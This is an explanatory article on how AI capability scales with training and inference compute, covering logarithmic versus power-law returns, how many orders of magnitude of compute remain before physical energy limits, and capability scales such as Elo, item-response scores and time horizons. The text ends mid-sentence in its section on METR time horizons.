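# Logarithmic and power-law returns of AI capability to compute

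## What diminishing returns to compute means

Returns to compute are the gains in ability that an artificial intelligence (AI) system gets from additional computing power. Since about 2020, developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have raised ability largely by adding computing power. These returns have diminished, in that each further gain has required a multiple of the computing power needed for the last one. Physics limits how much computing anyone can do, but that limit is many factors of ten above present use. How far AI could improve before reaching it depends on how quickly the returns diminish, and people use "diminish" to mean several different things.

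### Operations, training and inference

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores as a fixed number of digits plus an exponent, much like scientific notation. The European Union's AI Act has a slightly wider legal definition, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, that also counts the assignment of a floating-point number.

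The counts are so large that researchers state them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and three are a factor of 1,000. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. It also finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, lists the training compute of three OpenAI models: 4 × 10^21 operations for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before it, and each was noticeably better.

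Training compute is used to make a model, and inference compute is used to run it, including any reasoning it writes out before answering and any repeated attempts at a problem. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord compares the two to an employer getting better work by giving staff more years of training or more time for each task. Developers now use large amounts of both. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. In 2024 most of the research and development share went to experiments, so the figure for a final training run leaves out much of the compute a developer used to produce the model.

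Better software lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* therefore defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by that gain in efficiency. If new software needs a tenth as many operations as the old, 10^26 operations with the new software count as 10^27.

### Linear, power-law and logarithmic returns

Write C for compute and y for some measure of ability. Three formulas cover most of what people propose for the relation between them:

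- Linear returns: y = k × C
- Power-law returns: y = k × C^α
- Logarithmic returns: y = a + b × log10(C)

The constants k, a and b depend on the measure. Under linear returns, ten times the compute gives ten times the ability. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies ability by the same factor, 10^α, where α is the scaling exponent. An exponent of 1 makes returns linear, and an exponent between 0 and 1 means each extra operation adds less ability than the one before. Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount of ability, b, which the table below counts as one step.

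| Compute multiplied by | Linear | Power law, exponent 0.5 | Power law, exponent 0.05 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ability × 10 | ability × 3.2 | ability × 1.12 | 1 step more |
| 1,000 | ability × 1,000 | ability × 32 | ability × 1.41 | 3 steps more |
| 1,000,000 | ability × 1,000,000 | ability × 1,000 | ability × 2.0 | 6 steps more |

An exponent of 0.5 means taking the square root. An exponent of 0.05 is close to the one that OpenAI's 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reported for language models' error in predicting text.

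With such a small exponent, a power law is hard to tell from a logarithm over a short range. Suppose a system scores 100 and the logarithm adds 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. After one tenfold increase, both curves give 112. After six, the power law gives 200 and the logarithm 172, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. After twenty, they give 1,000 and 340. A forecast that extends the trend to physical limits therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve, but existing data may barely distinguish the two.

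### Less per operation, the same per tenfold increase

Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in compute raises capability by the same amount, b. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 operations takes another 9 × 10^24 operations, and going from 10^25 to 10^26 takes ten times as many extra operations for the same gain. The gain per extra operation therefore falls to a tenth with each step. The slope of the curve is b / (C × ln 10), where C is compute, so it is inversely proportional to C.

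Whether a reader notices the steady gains or the growth in compute behind them depends a good deal on the chart's scale. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rising in a nearly straight line against training compute and, separately, against inference compute. The horizontal axes were logarithmic. Ord calls these "log-x charts", and Forethought's essay on them argues that they make the trend look better than it is, because a straight line means that compute must grow exponentially to keep the gains constant.

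Inverting the formulas gives the compute needed to reach an ability y. Under logarithmic returns, it is 10^((y − a)/b), which is exponential in y. Under a power law, it grows as y^(1/α), so if α is 0.05, the compute needed rises with the 20th power of ability. Computer scientists usually regard exponential growth in required compute as a sign that a problem, or at least the current approach to it, is intractable. They view polynomial growth more favorably, but Forethought points out that the powers they have in mind rarely exceed 3.

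Progress can still be fast over time despite diminishing returns to compute. If compute grows exponentially, as it has, a constant gain per tenfold increase becomes a constant gain per year. Ord acknowledges this, calling progress impressive as a function of time even if it is unimpressive as a function of resources. But this pace depends on compute continuing to grow exponentially. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, interprets diminishing returns more as a rising operational burden than as a flattening curve. Lu argues that hardware, algorithms and whole computing systems must repeatedly become more efficient for the next multiple of compute to stay feasible.

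Two other uses of the phrase cause confusion. A one-line note on the website Gwern.net, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, reserves it for results worse than the known power laws predict. By that standard, a new model that lands exactly on the old curve shows no diminishing returns, however much it cost. Economists who study growth use the phrase for a different relation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies their equation to AI that helps build better AI. In this equation, the rate of improvement is proportional to A^r, where A is the current ability. Returns are decreasing if r is below 1, so that doubling ability less than doubles the speed of further improvement. Because the equation describes how ability feeds back into research, and not how much ability a given amount of compute produces, an argument about one relation does not settle the other.

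### Falling error and rising ability

A power law with a negative exponent describes a quantity that falls as compute grows. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and their loss, the average error in those predictions, follows such a law. With an exponent of −0.05, halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute, a factor of about a million.

In *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord turns this into a rising curve by defining accuracy as one divided by the loss. Halving the loss then doubles the accuracy, and accuracy grows as the 1/20th power of compute. The data are the same, but accuracy follows an exact power law only if the loss can fall to zero. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a formula with a floor, L = A × C^(−α) + L0, where L is the loss, A is a constant and L0 is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove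 because text is partly unpredictable. Each doubling of compute shrinks the portion above the floor by the same factor, but one divided by the loss can never rise past 1/L0. A power law for falling error may therefore imply a maximum accuracy, while a power law for rising ability has no maximum.

Time horizons are an example of the rising kind. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which researchers predict the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) fits a straight line to the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute. The line fits reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top end. A straight line between two logarithms is a power law, so time horizons measured in minutes show power-law returns.

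The same horizons can also be counted in doublings, so that going from one hour to two is one unit and going from two hours to four is another. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds a fixed number of doublings, so the returns are logarithmic, even though the models are the same. The shape of the returns describes how a particular measure changes with compute, so the claim that "intelligence" has logarithmic returns means little until someone says how to measure intelligence.

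### Altman's rule

The best-known version of that claim comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote in his blog post *Three Observations* that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Those resources are chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. Altman added that developers can apparently spend any amount of money and get continuous, predictable gains.

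The post is weak evidence for this rule. It gives no data, no unit of intelligence and no figure for how much a tenfold increase adds. It also combines data with compute, so a developer who multiplied compute alone might get less than the rule suggests. The post matters mainly because the head of a leading developer described the returns as logarithmic despite having a strong incentive to make spending on compute look attractive.

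Altman saw no conflict between the two. Another of the three observations is that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", from which Altman concluded that exponentially growing investment had no reason to stop soon. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources and value were only exponential in intelligence, value would follow a power law in resources. Super-exponential value would eventually outgrow any power law, so investors would get increasing financial returns even as the gains in intelligence diminished.

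### Three answers about physical limits

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that effective compute could grow by about 23 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by about 32 using all the energy of the Sun. People who accept estimates this large still disagree about what they imply.

Returns may fade so early that the physical limits on compute never matter. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson model a developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year and someone who spends a constant $1,000, with both benefiting from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The big spender's lead in loss widens at first, then narrows because both AI models are approaching the same floor. If ability flattens out in the same way, the last many orders of magnitude of compute before the physical limits would add almost nothing. Gundlach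 and colleagues limit the result to models that learn to predict a fixed body of text. They are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, or for training on data that AI systems generate.

A second view is that diminishing returns slow progress without stopping it. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord argues that steady gains from exponentially growing inputs cannot go on forever, and expects the boost from compute to become about half as strong as it has been since 2020. He leaves open the possibility that new methods will keep arriving as the gains from old ones shrink, each following an S-shaped curve of slow start, rapid gain and plateau. Together, these curves could produce a long upward trend, as they did for computer chips. Diminishing returns would then govern when AI reaches each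 level of ability, but would have little effect on the highest level it reaches.

The third answer is that if returns are logarithmic, the bounds are a real cap on ability. Twenty orders of magnitude more compute would multiply ability by 10^20 under linear returns, but would add only twenty equal steps under logarithmic returns. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to human IQ. It starts from a guess that each order of magnitude of effective training compute adds about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100, and that the solar system could support perhaps 25 orders of magnitude more compute than today's AI chips. Together these would add roughly 1,000 to 1,500 points, before any allowance for better algorithms. On this estimate, nobody could build a mind with an IQ of around 2,000 in the solar system. The post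 acknowledges that its figures are rough, and they extend the IQ scale far beyond the range of about 70 to 145 for which there is good statistical data.

The last two answers are compatible, since progress could slow down and also run into a cap. The first conflicts with the third, because a bound cannot limit the number of useful steps if those steps have run out long before it. Choosing among them takes an estimate, in this order:

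1. Count the orders of magnitude between present compute and the physical limits.
2. Choose a scale of capability with no top score, since a test that ends at 100% forces every curve to flatten.
3. Measure what each tenfold increase in training compute has added, using loss curves and ability scores, and compare the result with fields that have longer records, such as games and weather forecasting.
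4. Do the same for reinforcement learning and inference compute.
5. Add the gains from better software, counted as extra compute.
6. Convert the orders of magnitude into years.
7. Extend the curves to the limits, and ask what each further step of capability would be worth.

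## Counting the orders of magnitude left before physical limits

The room left for growth in compute is a ratio: the largest training run that physics allows, divided by the largest run so far. The size of the largest possible run depends on how many operations a computer can perform with each joule of energy and on how many joules it has. (A one-watt device uses one joule a second.)

orders left = log10(operations per joule × joules available / operations in the largest run so far)

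The answer is a logarithm, so a twofold error in any input changes it by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude. Larger disagreements usually come from people counting different things.

### The largest run so far

*Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 operations, more than 50 million times the total for OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018. Grok 4 previously held the record, at 5 × 10^26 operations.

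Bhatia calls these figures estimates, since large AI companies do not publish the details of their training. They come from Epoch AI, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’Ai?* (2026), which describes the institute's two main methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × operations per second per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice, after delays from memory and from communication between processors. The other way to estimate training compute, C, is from the model's size and training data, using C ≈ 6 × N × D. N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processes in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^23 operations. The formula needs a correction for models that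 use only some of their parameters for each token.

The hardware method can roughly check the figure for GPT-6 Astra. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called the model's training the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. Nvidia rates GPUs of the generation used at about 5 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At one-third utilization, 100,000 of them would perform 10^27 operations in about 70 days, or 140 days if they worked with 16-bit numbers at half the speed. Both are plausible lengths for a large training run.

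A developer can build a leading model with a smaller run than this. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. The counts below start from 10^27 operations. Starting from Grok 4 would add 0.3 orders of magnitude to each count, and starting from a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 would add at least one.

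### Operations per joule

Ordinary computers constantly erase information, and erasing it has a minimum energy cost. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out this cost in 1961. To erase a bit, a computer resets it to a fixed value, such as 0, whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the bit's entropy falls by k × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, they gain it as heat:

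E = k × T × ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, E, is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. One joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits, which Forethought rounds down to 3 × 10^20.

Forethought converts erasures into operations by considering arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. Each operation takes in two numbers and produces one, so it erases at least 8 of the 16 input bits. Forethought allows a little more for intermediate steps and rounds the total to 10 erasures per operation, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

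The allowance for intermediate steps is optimistic. A conventional multiplier circuit creates and discards many temporary bits while computing its answer. If a future chip still erased 100 bits per operation, the ceiling would be an order of magnitude lower.

Forethought puts current chips at about 10^13 operations per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. A calculation for data centers gives a somewhat lower figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated 8-bit speed as 1,979 teraFLOP per second, or about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so Colossus 2 could perform about 3 × 10^21 operations per second. The largest data centers have a power capacity of about a gigawatt, which implies about 3 ×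 10^12 operations per joule, seven orders of magnitude below the ceiling.

Chips of the current kind can close only part of that gap. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that they could become about 200 times more efficient, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. The remaining four or so orders of magnitude would require devices that work quite differently from today's transistors.

### Number precision

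The ceiling also depends on how many bits each number has. By Forethought's reasoning, an operation on 16-bit numbers erases about 20 bits, so a joule powers half as many operations as it does with 8-bit numbers. It powers about twice as many with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers. Each halving of precision therefore adds about 0.3 orders of magnitude to the count, even though the computer has no more energy and may do less useful work with each operation.

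Counts of past training runs have the same problem, because developers rarely say which precision they used. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cited Anthropic's figure of 10^26 operations and noted that it also covers the later stages of training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that one recent series of Claude models took 3 × 10^26 operations at 8 bits. Nesov could not tell which precision Anthropic was counting, and thought that training at 16 bits might explain part of the difference. Halving the precision usually doubles a chip's speed, but by Nesov's figures Nvidia's Rubin chips run 4.4 times faster at 8 bits than at 16. A developer who switched to 8-bit training on Rubin chips could report over four times as many operations from the same chips in the same time.

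These effects are small next to 17 orders of magnitude. They matter much more over a few years of growth, when a change in precision can look like a year's progress.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. Ordinary addition replaces two numbers, a and b, with their sum, which isn't enough to recover a and b. A computer could instead replace the pair (a, b) with (a, a + b). Subtracting a from a + b recovers b, so this operation erases nothing and requires no minimum energy.

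Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation this way. It performs the calculation while keeping every intermediate result, copies the answer to blank memory, and runs all the steps backward to restore its starting state. This takes about twice as many steps and a lot of memory. But the answer is the only new data to erase, so the minimum energy no longer grows with the number of operations.

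Real reversible computers would still lose some energy to electrical resistance and similar effects. In many designs, running more slowly reduces the energy lost per operation but requires more hardware to do the same work in the same time. Correcting errors also uses energy, because the computer eventually has to erase its record of them. No reversible machine yet competes with ordinary AI chips, but Landauer's argument does not rule one out, and Forethought accepts that reversible computing could exceed its ceiling. The counts of 17 and 27 orders of magnitude are therefore limits on conventional computing with a given supply of energy.

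### A year of sunlight

Sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun carries about 1,361 watts per square meter. Earth intercepts this light over an area of 1.28 × 10^14 square meters, which comes to 1.7 × 10^17 watts, or 5.5 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, that energy would power 1.6 × 10^44 operations. Dividing by 10^27 leaves a factor of 1.6 × 10^17, or 17.2 orders of magnitude.

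The Sun emits a total of 3.8 × 10^26 watts, or 1.2 × 10^34 joules in a year. The same calculation gives 3.6 × 10^53 operations, which is 26.6 orders of magnitude above GPT-6 Astra and 26.9 above Grok 4. The usual round figures of 17 and 27 orders of magnitude are therefore correct, given the assumptions.

The table shows how the count changes with less energy or worse chips. Each entry is the number of orders of magnitude above 10^27 for a year-long run with chips at their full rated speed.

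| Energy used in one year | Today's chips (10^13 per joule) | Chips 200 times better | Landauer's limit (3 × 10^19 per joule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity today (1.1 × 10^20 J) | 6.0 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth (5.5 × 10^24 J) | 10.7 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| The Sun's whole output (1.2 × 10^34 J) | 20.1 | 22.4 | 26.6 |

To reach the top left entry, the world would have to build enough chips to use all its electricity, and then use them all for one training run. This would require no new physics or technology.

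Using more energy accounts for over half of the 17.2 orders of magnitude. At the efficiency of Colossus 2 and a utilization of one third, a run of 10^27 operations takes about 10^15 joules. The sunlight reaching Earth in a year carries 9.7 orders of magnitude more energy, and better chips account for the other 7.5.

Nobody would use all of Earth's sunlight for computing. Panels covering a tenth of the planet and converting a quarter of the light would supply a fortieth of the energy, which lowers the count to 15.6. The one-year run is also arbitrary. A ten-year run would add one order of magnitude, and a five-week run would subtract one.

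A computer that used the Sun's whole output would also have to get rid of the heat. At 300 kelvin, a perfectly radiating surface sheds about 460 watts per square meter, so the machine would need the outer surface of a sphere with a radius 1.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is proportional to temperature, so at 30 kelvin a joule could power ten times as many operations. But each square meter would shed only a ten-thousandth as much heat, so the sphere would have to be 100 times wider. On Earth, a refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the lower temperature saved.

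### Why Forethought's total is smaller

Forethought's hardware estimates are lower. It estimates about 6 orders of magnitude from better chips, plus about 5 from producing more chips with energy captured on Earth, or 14 with all the Sun's energy. Its totals of 23 and 32, given earlier, also include 12 from better software. Without rounding, its hardware totals are about 12 orders for Earth and 21 for the Sun, about five fewer than the counts above.

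The main reason is that Forethought starts from all the world's AI chips rather than one training run. In March 2025 it estimated that data centers used 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity and that 10 to 20% of data centers served AI. That implies AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, or roughly 3 to 10 gigawatts. At 10^13 operations per joule, the middle of that range gives about 2 × 10^30 operations a year. Chip sales give a similar total. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts sales through 2025 at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s, which could perform 1.3 × 10^30 operations a year at their rated speed. Both totals are more than 1,000 times the operations that went into GPT-6 Astra. This difference in starting points accounts for about 3.3 of the missing orders of magnitude.

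The remaining two or so orders of magnitude come from the end of the calculation. Forethought assumes that AI's share of electricity grows about 100-fold, to between 10 and 30%, and that energy capture on Earth grows about 3,000-fold. AI would then have 1 to 3 × 10^15 watts, around a hundredth of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Forethought multiplies this by another billion for the Sun's total output, which again gives AI only part of the available power.

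The right starting point depends on the question. An estimate of how much more computing all AI systems together could do should start from the world's chips. For a forecast about one model, the size of a single training run is a better starting point, because the curves that relate capability to training compute describe individual models. Starting there makes the remaining room look larger, because developers could gain the first two or three orders of magnitude by using more of the existing chips for one run, and for longer.

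Forethought calls its estimate a rough research note, and its figure for AI's electricity use is already out of date. Epoch AI lists another large data center, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, as having the computing capacity of about 700,000 H100s and using 1.1 gigawatts of power. The world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would draw 13 gigawatts if they used as much power per unit of computing as Colossus 2, and 32 gigawatts if they used as much as New Carlisle. That is about 0.4 to 0.9% of world electricity. On that basis, the industry has used up around half an order of magnitude of the room that Forethought allowed for production.

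### Limits on speed, memory and communication

Other physical laws set much more distant limits. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with energy E can pass through at most 2E / (π × ħ) clearly distinguishable states per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. This comes to 6 × 10^33 steps per second for each joule. Unlike Landauer's limit, which concerns energy given off as heat, the theorem concerns energy the system contains, which a computer could in principle reuse at every step.

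The physicist Seth Lloyd applied the theorem in 2000 to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter. If all its mass-energy (E = mc²) were used for computation, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 steps per second. It would complete 1.7 × 10^58 steps in a year, more than the solar-powered run in the table above. But it would be a ball of radiation and particles at around 600 million degrees, which nobody knows how to control or even contain.

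| Bound | What it limits | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Heat from erasing a bit | k × T × ln 2 | 2.9 × 10^−21 J at 300 K |
| Margolus–Levitin | Speed, given energy | 2E / (π × ħ) | 6.0 × 10^33 steps per second per joule |
| Bremermann | Speed, given mass | mc² / h | 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram |
| Lloyd's computer | Speed, given mass | 2mc² / (π × ħ) | 5.4 × 10^50 steps per second for one kilogram |
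| Bekenstein | Memory, given energy and size | 2π × R × E / (ħ × c × ln 2) | 2.6 × 10^43 bits for one kilogram within a radius of one meter |
| Observable universe | All steps since the Big Bang | 2E × t / (π × ħ), roughly | 10^120 steps |

Hans-Joachim Bremermann published his version in 1962, using the ordinary Planck constant h. His figure is a quarter of Lloyd's because his argument about energy and time was looser. Lloyd derived the last figure in the table in 2002 by treating the matter and energy of the observable universe as one computer running for the universe's whole history. That figure is 93 orders of magnitude above the largest training run, but no part of the universe could use more than a tiny fraction of it.

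A floating-point operation might take 1,000 steps in this sense. Even so, a solar-powered computer performing 10^46 floating-point operations per second would need to contain only as much energy as about 20 grams of matter. It would run out of energy for erasing bits long before it reached the speed limit.

Memory is also unlikely to be the tightest limit, because a model's size grows more slowly than its training compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives about 10^21 parameters for the run of 1.6 × 10^44 operations. Stored at one byte each, these parameters would fill the memory of about 14 billion H100s, roughly 700 times the 20.2 million sold so far. Memory would therefore need to grow far less than the 17 orders of magnitude required for operations.

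Communication is a more serious obstacle, at least for the solar figure. In current training, many chips process different pieces of data, then pool their results to update a shared model before starting the next round. Large runs commonly take hundreds of thousands of rounds. Light takes about 29 minutes to cross the sphere described above, so signals could cross it only about 18,000 times in a year. A computer of that size could perform the 3.6 × 10^53 operations, but not in one tightly coordinated training run. Its parts would have to work independently for long stretches, or on separate models. The problem is mild on Earth, because light travels a distance equal to the planet's diameter in 43 milliseconds.

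### Common errors in the count

Many mistakes come from confusing a rate with a total. FLOP usually means a number of operations and FLOP/s means operations per second, but writers often use the terms loosely. Colossus 2 has a rated speed of 3 × 10^21 operations per second. At full speed, it could complete the 10^27 operations of GPT-6 Astra in four days, but comparing the two numbers directly would make it seem hundreds of thousands of times too small. Forgetting to multiply by the number of seconds in a year makes an annual total 7.5 orders of magnitude too low. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, avoids the problem by stating capacity in runs per month. Lee expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs per month by the end of 2027.

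Chips also run slower than their rated speed. The four days for Colossus 2 become 12 at one-third utilization, and 23 if the chips also use 16-bit numbers. An error of this size hardly affects a count of 17 orders of magnitude, but it distorts comparisons between the present and the near future if the forecast uses rated speeds but starts from a real run.

A company can have far more compute than it uses in a single run, and the world has more still. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to 2 to 3 million H100s. At full speed, those chips could perform more than 10^29 operations in a year. The run for GPT-6 Astra would use less than 1% of that.

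## Choosing a scale of capability that has no top score

Most tests of AI models report the percentage of questions answered correctly. This score stops at 100%, so it cannot show what 17 more orders of magnitude of compute would add, and it starts to mislead well before it reaches that limit. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute triples a model's odds of answering a typical question correctly. A model that starts at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) moves to 75% (3 to 1), then to 90%, 96.4% and 98.8%. The odds triple every time, but the gains shrink from 25 percentage points to 15, 6.4 and 2.4. A chart of these scores would suggest that returns were fading, when the gains shrink only because the scores are approaching 100%. Near 0%, a weak model's odds can likewise grow several-fold with little visible change in its score.

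*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples at both ends of the scoring range. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The usable range is often narrower than 0 to 100%. Guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

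Odds have no upper limit, so they can rise from 10:1 to 1,000,000:1 and beyond. Elo ratings, item-response scores and time horizons all rely on this property.

### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess players. If players A and B have ratings S_A and S_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A) / 400))

The expected result depends only on the difference between the players' ratings. A player rated 1,600 should beat one rated 1,500 with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, and a player rated 2,600 has the same chance against one rated 2,500. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. A draw counts as half a win.

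Organizers find the ratings by correcting them after each game. The usual rule adds K × (result − expected result) to a player's rating, where K is a constant such as 20. If the 1,500 player wins, the result is 1 and the expected result was 0.36, so that player gains about 13 points and the opponent loses 13. If the favorite wins, the favorite gains only about 7 points and the 1,500 player loses 7. The ratings settle once the formula predicts results correctly on average.

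Elo's formula is a rewritten form of the Bradley–Terry model, in which each player has a strength s:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B), where s = 10^(S/400)

The player rated 1,600 has a strength of 10,000 and the player rated 1,500 has a strength of 5,623, which again gives 64%. In *General capability*, an essay written under contract for Forethought, Lewis (2026) points out that these strengths have properties that most measures of ability lack. They have a true zero, which belongs to a player who always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent. Since the rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, each doubling adds about 120 points.

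AI models can earn Elo ratings without playing a game. On some websites, users choose the better of two models' answers, and programming contests rank entrants who solve the same problems. A test can also be treated as the opponent. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1 against the test, and one that scores 33% has odds of 1 to 2, so the first has twice the strength.

The Elo formula has no top rating, but a game may have one, because nobody can improve on perfect play. The best chess programs are close enough to perfect play that they nearly always draw from the normal starting position. Tournament organizers therefore start them from unbalanced positions, and Lewis asks whether the resulting ratings still measure skill at ordinary chess. Luck also makes the stronger player win less reliably at backgammon than at chess, so a given difference in skill produces a smaller difference in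 rating. An Elo point therefore doesn't represent the same difference in skill in every game.

### Item-response scores

Most AI models never compete head to head, and few have taken all the same tests. Item-response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gets around this by estimating the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, use this version:

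score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability and D is the test's difficulty. The slope, α, controls how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. The logistic (or sigmoid) function, σ, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model scores 73% when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units above, and 98% at four. C can keep rising after the score levels off near 100%.

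Researchers can put different tests on one scale if some models have taken more than one of them. Suppose model X scores 27% and model Y scores 88% on an easy test with a slope of 1. X is one unit below the test's difficulty and Y is two units above it, so Y is three units above X. On a harder test with the same slope, Y scores 27% and a newer model, Z, scores 73%, which puts Z two units above Y. Z is therefore five units above X, although the two never took the same test.

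Real tests have different slopes, which nobody knows in advance. If the harder test had a slope of 2, Z would be only one unit above Y. To work out the ratio between two slopes, researchers need scores on both tests from at least two models. Ho and colleagues fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and test. They left out any model with results on three tests or fewer.

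The data do not determine where the scale's zero lies or how large its unit is. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every ability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. Ho and colleagues fixed both the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as new results arrive, uses the same method with a different zero and unit. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI.

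Comparing gaps between scores is safer than comparing ratios, because ratios depend on where the scale's zero is set. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway from GPT-4, at 1.60, to GPT-5, at 2.65, whatever zero and unit are chosen. It would be a mistake to divide 2.65 by 1.60 and call GPT-5 66% more capable than GPT-4, since moving the zero would change that percentage.

A single score per model leaves out a good deal. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. They also suspect that the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have scored far enough above zero to show where the curve rises. Even the ranking can depend on the method. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, note that two models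 with the same percentage correct can receive different ability scores if they missed different questions, because some questions carry more weight in the fit. They argue that any score depends on a theory of what capability is, and that testers should state theirs.

A high score also does not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

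### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced time horizons to measure capability in a familiar unit. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

The first step is to time people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. (The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, so one very slow attempt has less influence than it would on an ordinary average.) A model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

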